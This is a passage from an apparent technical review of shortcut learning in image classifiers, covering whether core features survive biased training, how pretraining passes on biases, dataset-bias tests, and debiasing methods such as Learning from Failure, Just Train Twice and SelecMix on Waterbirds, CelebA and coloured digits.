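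Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, report that the numbers of shape and texture neurons are strongly anti-correlated across models, and see this as evidence that the two compete. But Islam and colleagues' counting method would produce some anti-correlation by itself, because the total is fixed and a larger share for one property leaves less for the other.

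Islam and colleagues' other experiment is more informative because it includes an untrained network. They froze a ResNet-50 and trained three convolutional layers on top of it to mark the pixels that belong to an object. The score measures how much the marked area overlaps the object's true area, and 100% is a perfect match.

| Frozen network | Outline of the object | Outline and category |
|---|---|---|
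| Untrained | 58.0% | 6.0% |
| Trained on ImageNet | 79.8% | 61.6% |
| Not frozen, trained for this task | 82.2% | 68.1% |

Much of the outline could be recovered from an untrained network, but almost none of the category information could. The category information depended heavily on texture. When Islam and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on repainted images, its score for outline and category fell to 8.5%. Hermann and colleagues could decode shape from similar images, probably because they had also fitted their classifier to images in which shape and texture conflict. A classifier fitted only to images in which the two agree can perform well without separating them.

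### What the decoder adds and what it misses

A successful decoding test on balanced data is nearly sufficient evidence that last-layer retraining can repair a biased network, because that retraining fits the same kind of classifier. More evidence is needed to show that the network learned the core feature from biased training, or that its own decisions depend on that feature.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, designed an unusually clean control for the first of these, using language. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A classifier fitted to the networks' features still distinguished past from present with up to about 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This was practically the same accuracy as for networks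 trained on sentences with mixed tenses.

Most of this came from pretrained word representations. In one type of network trained on the full dataset, accuracy was 82.5% with pretrained representations and 61.4% with randomly initialized ones. The Waterbirds experiments have the same weakness, but the Dominoes experiments avoid it because their networks were trained from scratch.

A network can also learn a feature and then not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that later layers may never use information left over from earlier processing. Testing whether a network uses information requires an intervention, such as the amnesic probing described in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). Researchers remove the information that a decoder has found and measure how the network's behaviour changes. Studies using this method on language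 models found that information can be decoded accurately without mattering for the task.

The grey-background test is also an intervention, but on the image rather than the features. The network's original last layer correctly classifies birds on grey backgrounds, so the bird must affect its scores. For the Dominoes networks with 0% worst-group accuracy, decoding alone provides no evidence that the core feature affects the scores.

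Islam and colleagues deleted the 300 features that their method linked most strongly to shape. The score for outline and category, with a simpler one-layer read-out, fell from 50.9% to 38.0%. Deleting 300 texture features instead lowered it to 37.6%, and deleting 300 features linked to neither lowered it to 40.0%. The read-out therefore depended about as much on features labeled "texture" as on those labeled "shape".

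The decoder may also learn the task itself rather than read out features the network already has. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a check called selectivity, which is the decoder's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. If the control task has arbitrary labels, a decoder that also does well on it can learn the answers by itself. Linear decoders reduce this risk, and testing on new images prevents memorised answers from raising the score. But a linear decoder can still combine features that training never emphasised into a useful answer, as the transfer control on coats and dresses showed.

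Decoders can also miss information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that information can be present without being linearly decodable, so the failure on cars and trucks doesn't prove that the networks had lost all information about vehicles. However, a last layer could not have used information in that form.

Even linearly decodable features can be easy to miss if they account for little of the variation in a network's representations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to report two properties of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy property was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly, and both mattered equally for its output. Yet the easy property accounted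 for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer, and a plot of the two directions with the most variation showed almost no trace of the hard one.

This matters because linear classifiers favour directions with large variation, as Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, demonstrate. Such classifiers usually carry a penalty on the sum of their squared weights. If every direction is rescaled to have a variance of 1, that penalty becomes proportional to

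*v*₁²/λ₁ + *v*₂²/λ₂ + … + *v*ₙ²/λₙ

where *v* is the weight on a rescaled direction and λ is now that direction's original variance. To have the same effect on the score, a direction with a hundredth of the variance costs a hundred times as much. A core feature that is harder than the shortcut may well lie in such directions, and the decoder then gives it too little weight.

Holstege and colleagues propose whitening the features before fitting the classifier, which gives all directions equal variance and removes the correlations between them. In simulated data, they gave the shortcut a large scale and made it match the label 90% of the time. Ordinary logistic regression relied on the shortcut and used random noise to fit the examples that contradicted it, even though the core feature was available. With whitening, accuracy was almost perfect even in the worst group, as long as there were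 fewer noise features than training examples. Whitening also improved robustness on standard benchmarks. Kirichenko and colleagues rescaled each feature separately before decoding, which leaves the correlations in place, so their figures may understate how much core information was available.

### Newer networks

ResNet-50 is still a standard model in this research. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) used it for both Waterbirds and CelebA in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

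The training method seems to affect which features a vision transformer relies on. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) measured how strongly irrelevant parts of an image influence the classification, and concluded that a model trained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabeled images, probably emphasized core features more than the alternatives did. This is evidence about reliance, so it doesn't establish whether a core feature can still be decoded from a network that relies on a shortcut.

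Waterbirds may not answer that question for some recent models because it is too easy. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) planned to use it with DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer, but the models did not seem to pick up the link between background and bird. The measurements were too noisy to be useful, so the paper left them out of its final evaluation and suggested trying other correlations, such as the one in coloured digits.

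## What pretraining contributes, and which biases it passes on

To measure how much ImageNet pretraining contributes to performance on Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues froze an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and fitted only a new last layer on group-balanced Waterbirds images. This network reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. When they first trained the whole network on the biased Waterbirds training set and then replaced the last layer in the same way, worst-group accuracy was 92.9%.

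Training on Waterbirds therefore added less than five points, and perhaps only three, since the same procedure averaged 91.1% over three runs in another of their experiments. It added almost nothing to ConvNeXt Large, a newer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a much larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. That network scored 94.0% without Waterbirds training and 94.3% with it. Many bird types in Waterbirds are classes in ImageNet-22k, so the network had more or less learned the task already.

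A high score on Waterbirds after last-layer retraining is thus good evidence that a network can tell birds from backgrounds, but not that it learned to do so from biased data. Group DRO reached 91% with the same ResNet-50, less than three points above a network whose feature extractor was never trained on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of feature learning, especially after large-scale pretraining. The dataset can still show whether a method weights the features well. On their other image datasets, training on the task made the core features easier to decode in every model. On CelebA, a frozen network could reach 88.3%, compared with 92.2% for the best network trained on the task.

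### Ordinary accuracy as a guide to core features

The same study compared architectures and pretraining methods, using 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 each on satellite images and chest X-rays. The satellite task is to recognise 62 types of building or land use, and its groups are regions of the world. For each model, Izmailov and colleagues measured mean accuracy, with groups weighted as in training, and worst-group accuracy before and after last-layer retraining.

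After retraining, worst-group accuracy rose linearly with mean accuracy on every dataset except the X-rays. Before retraining, the relationship was looser. Many Waterbirds models had a worst-group accuracy of about 20% regardless of their mean accuracy. On CelebA, the best worst-group accuracy before retraining was 51%, from a ResNet-101 with a mean accuracy of 95.45%, although a ConvNeXt XLarge had a higher mean of 96.2%. The more accurate networks had generally learned the core feature better, but their original last layers didn't always use it.

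Someone who plans to retrain the last layer can therefore choose a feature extractor by its ordinary accuracy, which requires no group labels. It's less clear what makes an extractor good, because the models differed in architecture, size and pretraining data. On Waterbirds, part of the trend may reflect how many birds the pretraining data contained. Izmailov and colleagues found no qualitative difference between vision transformers and convolutional networks, though they note that their default settings were poorly suited to some of the transformers.

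The X-rays are an exception because, as far as the researchers know, every patient in the dataset with a chest drain, the shortcut, is sick. Relying on the drain therefore reduces accuracy only for sick patients who don't have one. With one of the four groups empty, the data also can't be balanced by group, so Izmailov and colleagues fitted the new last layer on all the held-out images.

Retraining raised the AUC only slightly, from 68.8% to 71.6%, for the group of sick patients that the network recognised less well. AUC is the probability that a network gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one, and guessing gives 50%. Treatments probably create shortcuts of this kind in other medical data too, and where they do, balancing groups is the wrong method.

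The researchers compared pretraining methods by training five versions of a ResNet-50 on each task. One started from random weights, one from ordinary ImageNet training with labels, and three from methods that learn from unlabeled ImageNet images (DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins). Pretraining with labels worked best, and the label-free methods were close behind. The random start was not competitive on Waterbirds or the satellite images, but it trailed by much less on CelebA, which has far more training images. Pretraining helped even on satellite images, which look very different from ImageNet photographs, so it must supply more than ready-made object categories.

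### Biased task data still set the weights

A classifier can be biased even when its feature extractor has good core features. In *Mitigating Biases in Blackbox Feature Extractors for Image Classification Tasks*, Basu, Mallick and Babu (2024) froze two pretrained networks, ViT-H (a very large vision transformer) and ResNet-18 (a small convolutional network). They then fitted a last layer for each network to three versions of the Waterbirds training set.

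| Images used to fit the last layer | Worst group, ViT-H | Worst group, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training set | 88.0% | 38.9% |
| Contradicting examples removed | 80.1% | 18.2% |
| Group-balanced | 92.4% | 83.6% |

ResNet-18 encodes the birds well enough for 83.6% accuracy, but a last layer trained on biased data mostly uses the background. ViT-H encodes the birds so clearly that its last layer relies on them even when the background predicts the label perfectly. But this advantage is specific to the task. On CelebA's hair colours, ViT-H had a worst-group accuracy of only 6.7%, compared with 27.2% for ResNet-18.

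Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, propose that whether pretraining helps depends on why a network fails on new images. By their rule, pretraining helps when the images contain something absent from the training data, such as night scenes if all the training photographs show daylight, but not when they contain only familiar things in different proportions, such as more waterbirds on land.

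The argument starts from logistic regression, a linear classifier. Gradient descent changes its weights by

change in *w* = step size × error × *x*

for each training input *x*. If some entry of *x* is zero in every training example, the weight on that entry never changes. More generally, suppose the training inputs vary only in some directions and the loss has a minimum. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove that training then ends at

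*w* = *w*\* + the part of the initial weights that lies outside those directions

where *w*\* depends only on the training data. Pretraining enters through the initial weights, so it affects only how the classifier responds to things that never varied in training. Backgrounds do vary in Waterbirds, so the biased data fully determine the weight on them.

The theorem assumes fixed inputs, but pretraining a deep network changes the features that the last layer receives. This is why ViT-H and ResNet-18 could differ by almost 50 points on Waterbirds even though their last layers were fitted to the same images.

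Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured "effective robustness", which is how much more accurate a pretrained network is on shifted test data than would be expected of a network trained from scratch with the same ordinary accuracy. Pretraining gave almost no effective robustness when they tinted ImageNet photographs so that the tint correlated with the label in training but not in testing. It gave substantial effective robustness when the test photographs were upside down or had tints that never occurred in training. They also tested 55 pretrained models on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected to resemble the original ones. The largest effective robustness was 1.8%, although one of the models had a billion parameters and had learned from two billion captioned images.

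If the two problems are separate, a small unbiased dataset may be enough, because pretraining can make up for its lack of variety. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took photographs of women from CelebA and edited each one to change only the hair colour, from blond to another colour or the reverse. They fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions, on 64 of these originals and edits. This made it more robust than fine-tuning it on all of CelebA did, even though the 64 images included no men. Networks trained from scratch on the edited photographs needed many more of them to reach similar accuracy.

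Pretraining and last-layer retraining also corrected mostly different errors on the satellite images. A network that used both corrected most of the errors that either one corrected alone.

### How a bias survives fine-tuning

The same mathematics implies that if task training leaves some weights unchanged, it also preserves any bias they carry. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) made this argument in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* and tested it by planting a shortcut. They added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs, trained a ResNet-18 on the result, and adapted the network to other datasets that contained no such squares. When they then added the square to test images, the network misclassified many that it had previously got right.

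Retraining only the last layer produced this effect, and fine-tuning every layer produced a weaker one. Marking a small share of the photographs was enough to cause it, and marking more did not consistently increase it.

They also tried to remove the bias by adding the square to the target data at random, so that it appeared equally often in every class. Fine-tuning the whole network on these images worked, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove the bias, perhaps because the square and the objects are entangled in the frozen features. This is a concern for last-layer retraining, which relies on balanced data like this.

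Biases can carry over from pretraining even when nobody has planted a pattern in the data. Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on photographs in which most of the old people were men and most of the young ones women. They then retrained its last layer on data balanced by age and gender, but it was still more likely to call men old. In another test, they laid a chain-link pattern over CIFAR-10 images, which are small pictures of animals and vehicles. Networks pretrained on ImageNet, which has a class for chain-link fences, then predicted one particular class more often, while networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were unaffected.

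How often this matters in practice depends on the task. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) pretrained one ResNet-50 to classify CelebA faces by gender, and three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces respectively. They fine-tuned all the layers of each network on 1,024 images for each of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the gap between women and men in the rate of false positives, such as labelling someone as having eyebags when they have none. The network pretrained on gender was more biased than the others for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags), but not for the other seven.

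Inherited bias was larger when gender predicted the attribute strongly in the fine-tuning data and when gender was easier to learn than the attribute. It shrank as the fine-tuning set grew. The choice of pretrained network stopped mattering at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eyebags.

Wang and Russakovsky then raised the share of women among the people with eyebags in the fine-tuning set, either by collecting different images or by giving some existing images more weight. They didn't change the test set, where only 20% of the people with eyebags were women. The table shows the results for a network pretrained without labels using MoCo.

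| Women among people with eyebags | AUC, new images | Gap, new images | AUC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points | 0.89 | 45 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points | 0.89 | 34 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points | 0.86 | 17 points |

Moving from 20% to 30% cut the gap considerably and barely lowered AUC. The correlation was also present in the fine-tuning data, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the original gap came from pretraining, though that may not matter to someone who only wants a less biased classifier.

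A similar change helped networks recognize objects that look different in poorer countries. When an ImageNet network was fine-tuned on 128 images, 10% of them from the geographically diverse Dollar Street collection, its top five predictions included the correct label for 8.4% of Dollar Street's test images. A network pretrained on more diverse photographs reached 13.1%. Raising the share of Dollar Street images to 20% increased the ImageNet network's accuracy to 21.7%.

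Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion because they froze layers. This fits the yellow-square experiment, where balanced data removed the bias only if every layer could change. But the bias survived even full fine-tuning when the target data never contained the square. Correcting an inherited bias with balanced data therefore requires knowing about the bias and having images in which it misleads the model.

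### Telling datasets apart

Few people know what biases a large pretraining collection contains. One way to look for them, proposed by Torralba and Efros in 2011, is to train a classifier to name the dataset an image came from. If the datasets were all fair samples of the visual world, the classifier should do no better than guessing. Liu and He ran this test in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) on three huge collections of internet images, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A network trained on a million images from each classified new images with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%.

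When Liu and He randomly split a single collection into three "datasets", accuracy on new images stayed at chance, so memorising training images does not by itself explain the network's accuracy on real datasets. Features learned without dataset labels also carry information about which dataset an image came from. A linear classifier on top of a frozen network pretrained only on ImageNet identified the dataset with 76.2% accuracy.

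They then tested whether networks trained to identify which dataset an image came from had learned features that could help to recognise objects. They froze the networks and fitted a linear classifier on their features for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Frozen features | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 6.7% |
| Trained to tell three datasets apart | 27.7% |
| Trained to tell six datasets apart | 34.8% |
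| MAE, a standard method without labels | 68.0% |

So even a task that rewards only dataset bias produced features that are somewhat useful for recognising objects. The gain could come from knowledge of objects that are more common in one dataset than another, or from general-purpose detectors of edges and textures. A network trained to distinguish images by a purely technical difference would have been a useful control.

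*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) followed up by examining which concepts and objects each dataset covers. But Saleknia and Sabokrou argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) that most of the high accuracy has little to do with content. The datasets differ in the original size of their images, and resizing images to a standard size leaves slight traces. Networks could even name the dataset from computer-generated patterns with no meaningful content. Liu and He's experiments also seem to support this, since a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, far above the human average.

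Liu and He had tried to rule out such cues by blurring the images, adding noise, and altering their colours. Saleknia and Sabokrou reply that traces of resizing can survive these changes, although the 68.4% accuracy on images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels is harder to explain this way. They instead clustered the images using features from DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, and found that the clusters matched the datasets at a level close to chance.

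That test probably underestimates the difference in content. Clustering finds the largest differences between images, such as those between portraits and beaches, but two datasets can both contain portraits and beaches and still differ in less obvious ways. The true difference presumably lies between the two estimates.

### Traces of the camera

Image size is one of many technical properties that leave marks in the pixels. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examines others, including JPEG compression, sharpening, camera model, aperture and focal length. People rarely notice these marks, but a model can use them as shortcuts because photographers use different equipment for different subjects. In LAION, a collection of captioned internet images, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

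The first test checked whether image properties such as JPEG settings could be decoded, and the second measured whether they interfere with recognition. In the second test, a classifier labels each test image according to the images most similar to it in the network's feature space. In one condition, the images of the correct class share the test image's JPEG settings and all the others have different ones. The other condition reverses this. A network that ignores compression would be equally accurate in both conditions, so the difference in accuracy measures how much compression interferes with recognition.

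Networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k were more sensitive to JPEG settings than those pretrained on standard ImageNet. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between class and JPEG settings was 0.067 in ImageNet-21k and 0.047 in standard ImageNet. Both associations are tiny, and the datasets differ in other ways, so Stojnić and colleagues also controlled the association directly. They assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class and varied how many images followed the assignment. When no images followed it, a ResNet-50 could barely predict the settings. As more images followed it, the network predicted the settings better, and they interfered more with its recognition of image content. Its accuracy on ordinary images eventually fell. The network also became better at predicting resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not manipulated.

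A repeat of the experiment on LAION, this time with camera properties, used three training subsets of 6.4 million images. The association between caption topic and camera settings was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 in the three subsets, and the subset with the strongest association consistently produced the most distraction.

In a layer-by-layer comparison, every network encoded JPEG traces in its early layers. The traces became harder to decode towards the output in the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, but easier in the one trained with a strong association between the traces and the labels. The traces are therefore most likely to reach the last layer when they helped to predict the labels during training.

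Altering colours, blurring, and converting some images to greyscale during training greatly reduced the sensitivity. For a ResNet-50, these changes also raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, from 26.4% to 30.0%. For networks that were already trained, Stojnić and colleagues added a linear layer on top of the frozen features and trained it to make the JPEG settings hard to predict while keeping the features close to their original values. The layer also reduced sensitivity to the other properties, and ordinary recognition stayed the same or improved slightly. A linear layer can only recombine existing features, so much of the trace must be separable from the content. On unusual test images, the layer helped the most sensitive networks most, but it sometimes hurt DINOv2, which was already among the least sensitive.

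### Encoders whose weights nobody can change

Some companies offer a feature extractor only through an online service, and other extractors are too large for most users to retrain. Basu and colleagues looked for a way to remove bias without retraining the extractor or using group labels. They placed an adapter, a small network with one hidden layer, between the frozen extractor and the last layer.

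Debiasing methods designed for fully trainable networks gave uneven results when the pretrained network was frozen. With a frozen ResNet-18, one such method, Learning from Failure, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 38.9% to 66.1% but lowered it on CelebA from 27.2% to 13.3%.

Their own method first makes the bias worse. They train an adapter with a heavy penalty on large weights, which leads it to fit the aligned examples and neglect the contradicting ones. Next they sort the training images into clusters by the adapter's features, in the hope that each cluster will correspond to a shortcut value, such as water backgrounds. A second adapter then learns the task with a margin for each class that depends on the cluster:

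margin = 1 − share of the class in the cluster

If 95% of the images in a cluster are waterbirds, the margin is 0.05 for waterbirds and 0.95 for landbirds. The loss adds the margin to the angle between an image's features and the weights of its class, so a landbird in this cluster has to match the landbird weights much more closely than a waterbird has to match the waterbird weights to get the same loss. Random variation in the margins limits the damage from clustering errors.

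With the frozen ResNet-18, worst-group accuracy rose to 80.3% on Waterbirds and 81.6% on CelebA. The Waterbirds figure is close to the 83.6% the same extractor reached with group-balanced data. One fixed margin for every image gave only 55.8%, so most of the improvement depends on the clusters.

The method still needs some group information. Basu and colleagues choose between models using a small validation set in which all groups are equally large, and assembling that set requires knowing the groups. The method also assumes that the extractor encodes the shortcut strongly enough for the first adapter to pick it up. If the second stage fails, the user may be left with a classifier more biased than the one they started with.

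## How contradicting examples expose a shortcut

In 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, the background matches the bird. On those images, a classifier that uses only the background makes the same predictions as one that recognises every bird, so accuracy on them can't show which of the two a network resembles. The two classifiers differ only on the 240 images where the background contradicts the bird, so the background classifier still scores 95.0% on the full training set.

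The same arithmetic applies to biases that nobody added deliberately. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a toxicity test that involves counting follicles, the ovarian structures that hold egg cells, in images of rat tissue. A follicle's stage depends on the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger than primordial ones. Size points to the right stage in 1,235 of the 1,507 images, so a rule based on size alone would be 82% accurate. Only the other 272 images, which show large primordial follicles and small growing ones, can reveal whether a network uses the cell layers.

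A correlation in the training data doesn't always make a network fail on contradicting examples. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on coloured digits whose colour matched the digit in 99% of images. When the task was to name the digit, accuracy on balanced test data was 50.3%, compared with 96.4% after training without the correlation. When the task was to name the colour, accuracy was almost 100% with or without the correlation. Nam and colleagues conclude that a correlated feature does harm only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. Results on Waterbirds fit this rule less well, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks relied heavily on the misleading feature whichever of the two features they were trained to name. However, that experiment used a perfect correlation and a pretrained network.

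### Labelling by hand

The most direct way to find contradicting examples is to have people record the shortcut value of each image. This requires knowing what the shortcut is and checking many images. With the proportions in the Waterbirds training set, someone has to check about 20 images to find each contradicting one, and about 86 to find each waterbird on land.

A handful of examples is too few even for testing. If a network's true accuracy on a group is 75%, an estimate from 10 images has a standard error of about 14 points, and one from 100 images has a standard error of about 4. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, had this problem when comparing debiasing methods on small, strongly biased datasets. They gave the validation set the same bias as the training set, as would often happen in practice,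 so it contained too few contradicting examples to choose reliably between models or settings.

They also tried labelling images in bulk with Spectral Relevance Analysis. It computes a heatmap for each image, showing which pixels contributed most to the network's decision, and groups similar heatmaps into clusters. A person then labels whole clusters instead of single images. The method worked poorly when the features were complex or the rare groups were very small. Labelling by hand is also hardest in these cases.

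### Mining the errors of a biased network

If a network relies on a shortcut, its errors should include many contradicting examples. Learning from Failure therefore trains two networks side by side. One is deliberately biased, and the other's training emphasizes the images that the biased one gets wrong.

To strengthen the bias, Nam and colleagues replace cross-entropy with a generalised version,

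loss = (1 − *p*^*q*) / *q*

where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. Each image then pulls on the weights *p*^*q* times as hard as it would with cross-entropy. Images that the network already classifies well keep most of their influence, while those it gets wrong lose most of theirs.

With cross-entropy, the shortcut stops growing once the pulls of aligned and contradicting images cancel. At that point, if 95% of images are aligned and *q* is 0.7, the new loss multiplies each aligned image's pull by 0.96 and each contradicting image's pull by 0.12. Together, the aligned images then pull about eight times as hard as the contradicting ones, so the shortcut keeps growing.

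The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy (CE), but weights each image by

*W* = CE of the biased network / (CE of the biased network + CE of the second network)

Suppose the second network gives an image's correct label a probability of 50%. If the biased network gives that label 1%, the image gets a weight of 0.87. If the biased network gives it 99%, the weight is 0.014. Both networks update on every batch, so the weights change throughout training.

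When colour matched the digit in 99.5% of training images, Learning from Failure raised accuracy on balanced test data from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO reached only 59.7%, even though it had group labels. When colour matched the digit in 99% of images, replacing Learning from Failure's deliberately biased network with an ordinary one reduced accuracy from 74.0% to 49.9%, no better than standard training. An ordinary network eventually fits the contradicting examples too, so its losses no longer distinguish them from the rest.

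Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a simpler procedure. They train a network normally but stop early, before it can memorise the rare images, and collect every training image it misclassifies. They then train a new network on a dataset that contains each of these images many times and every other image once. The number of repeats and the stopping point are both adjustable settings. On Waterbirds, the first network worked best when they stopped training it after 40 to 60 passes through the data.

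Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Group DRO did better, with 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. Mean accuracy on Waterbirds, with groups weighted as in training, fell from 97.3% to 93.3%.

The error set is much less pure than the idea suggests. Liu and colleagues report the factor by which each group is over-represented among the errors, and multiplying each factor by the group's size gives the make-up of the set.

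| Group | Share of training set | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | about 1% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | about 27% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 19% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | about 53% |

The error set includes 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but more than half of its images are aligned, and almost all of those show waterbirds on water. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because waterbirds are rare in the training set. The pattern is the same in CelebA, where blond women make up about three quarters of the error set.

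These aligned images are useful. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. When they instead replaced every image in the set with a random one from the same group, accuracy hardly changed. The method therefore works by changing the proportions of the groups, not by finding particularly informative images. Some of its benefit comes from balancing the two kinds of bird rather than from contradicting the background.

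Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure still need group labels for choosing their settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, Just Train Twice fell to 62.5% on the worst group of Waterbirds and Learning from Failure to 44.1%, both below well-tuned standard training. The labelled set can be small, though. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% with 119 labelled validation images, but only 76.0% with half as many.

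### Errors with other causes

A network can misclassify an image because the label is wrong or the bird is hard to see. A network that relies on the background can't distinguish a waterbird on water wrongly labelled "landbird" from an image that contradicts the shortcut. If 0.5% of the images contradict the shortcut and 1% have wrong labels, a perfect list of the biased network's errors would contain two mislabelled images for every contradicting example. Giving the listed images more weight would then mostly teach the second network the wrong labels. Images that are hard to classify do less damage because their labels are correct, but they make contradicting examples a smaller share of the errors, particularly when the network learns the shortcut and the core feature at the same time.

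Mining can also fail because most images lack the shortcut. In Waterbirds, every background points to one label or the other. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is unusual. In COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, skateboards are associated with men, but few of the photographs show one. By the paper's measure, only 8% of COCO images have a feature that predicts the label to any notable degree, compared with 100% in the usual benchmarks. The paper calls the remaining images bias-neutral.

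A biased network has no shortcut on bias-neutral images, so it learns the core feature from them. Its loss on these images becomes low, so Learning from Failure gives them little weight, although they are the best images for learning that feature. Kuang and colleagues tested this on coloured digits in which only some colours were strongly tied to a digit. Standard training reached 85.2% accuracy on contradicting examples, while Learning from Failure reached only 58.0%. On data without any colour bias, Learning from Failure lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 70.2%. Using the method as a precaution, without knowing whether the data are biased, could therefore reduce accuracy considerably.

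The remedy is to cut the images shown to the biased network into patches and shuffle them. This destroys the shape of the digit but leaves its colour, so the biased network can learn little except the shortcut. Accuracy on contradicting examples rose from 58.0% to 90.6%, and accuracy on the unbiased data recovered to 93.2%. On unbiased small photographs of animals and vehicles, accuracy recovered only partly, to 57.3%, compared with 67.9% for standard training. The method also requires knowing that the core feature is shape and that the shortcut would survive the shuffling.

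### Mixing images

Giving more weight to existing contradicting examples doesn't add any variety. In Waterbirds, a network that sees its 56 waterbirds on land twenty times as often still sees only 56 of them, and may memorise them. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *SelecMix*, make new ones by blending pairs of training images. They look for two kinds of contradicting pair:

- Contradicting positives have the same label but dissimilar shortcut features, such as a red 0 and a green 0 when most 0s are red.
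- Contradicting negatives have different labels but similar shortcut features, such as a red 0 and a red 6.

Either kind of pair normally includes at least one contradicting example. Nobody has labelled the shortcut, so Hwang and colleagues train an auxiliary network that places images with the same label close together. Its loss gives extra weight to pairs that are already close, which makes the network group images mainly by the shortcut. Learning from Failure similarly favours images that are already easy to classify.

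For each batch of images, the algorithm chooses at random between the two kinds of pair and then does the following for every image *x*ᵢ:

1. For contradicting positives, it picks the image *x*ₖ that has the same label and is least similar to *x*ᵢ in the auxiliary network. For contradicting negatives, it picks the most similar image with a different label.
2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and takes *m* to be the smaller of that number and 1 minus it, so *m* is never more than one half.
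3. It creates the image *m* *x*ᵢ + (1 − *m*) *x*ₖ and gives it the label of *x*ₖ.

Most training images are aligned, so *x*ᵢ usually is too, and its unusual partner probably contradicts the shortcut. The partner makes up 75% of the blend on average and supplies the whole label. A red 0 paired with a red 6 becomes a red 6 with a faint 0 over it, labelled 6. In effect, the method adds aligned images as noise to contradicting ones and also shows the contradicting ones more often.

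When 0.5% of examples contradicted the shortcut, SelecMix raised accuracy on coloured digits from 35.7% to 70.5%, compared with 63.9% for Learning from Failure. The standard mixup technique, which blends random pairs, reached only 36.9%, so the gain comes from choosing the pairs. On face photographs, where the task was to judge age and the shortcut was gender, SelecMix raised accuracy from 56.2% to 71.6%. It also held up better than earlier methods when some labels were wrong. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to the blending, which is known to make training more robust.

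Scarcity is still a problem. When contradicting examples make up 0.5% of the images, a batch of 200 contains one on average, and many batches contain none. The algorithm still pairs every image with the best candidate available, even if the two don't form a contradicting pair. The auxiliary network's features can also capture the shortcut poorly. A linear classifier fitted to its features for the face photographs predicted gender correctly only 59% of the time, so many of the pairs there may not have been contradicting. Hwang and colleagues warn that their method could increase reliance on a shortcut if the network doesn't learn the shortcut first, and that their test data was designed so that it would.

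### Generating counterexamples

Image editing can create contradicting examples that are missing from the training set. The simplest way is to paste an object onto another background, as in Waterbirds. *DDB* (2025) instead keeps the background of an aligned image and uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to replace the object with one from the other class, so a landbird in a forest becomes a waterbird in the same forest. It then filters out unwanted images using the original classifier and a measure of which pixels influenced that classifier.

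Both approaches require knowing which part of the image is the object and which is the shortcut. Bender and colleagues avoid this requirement with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which uses the classifier's mistakes to find the shortcut. A generator edits a training image as little as possible until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the true label has changed too. If it hasn't, the edit must have altered something irrelevant that the classifier relies on. The method adds the edited image to the training set with its original label, retrains the classifier, and repeats the process.

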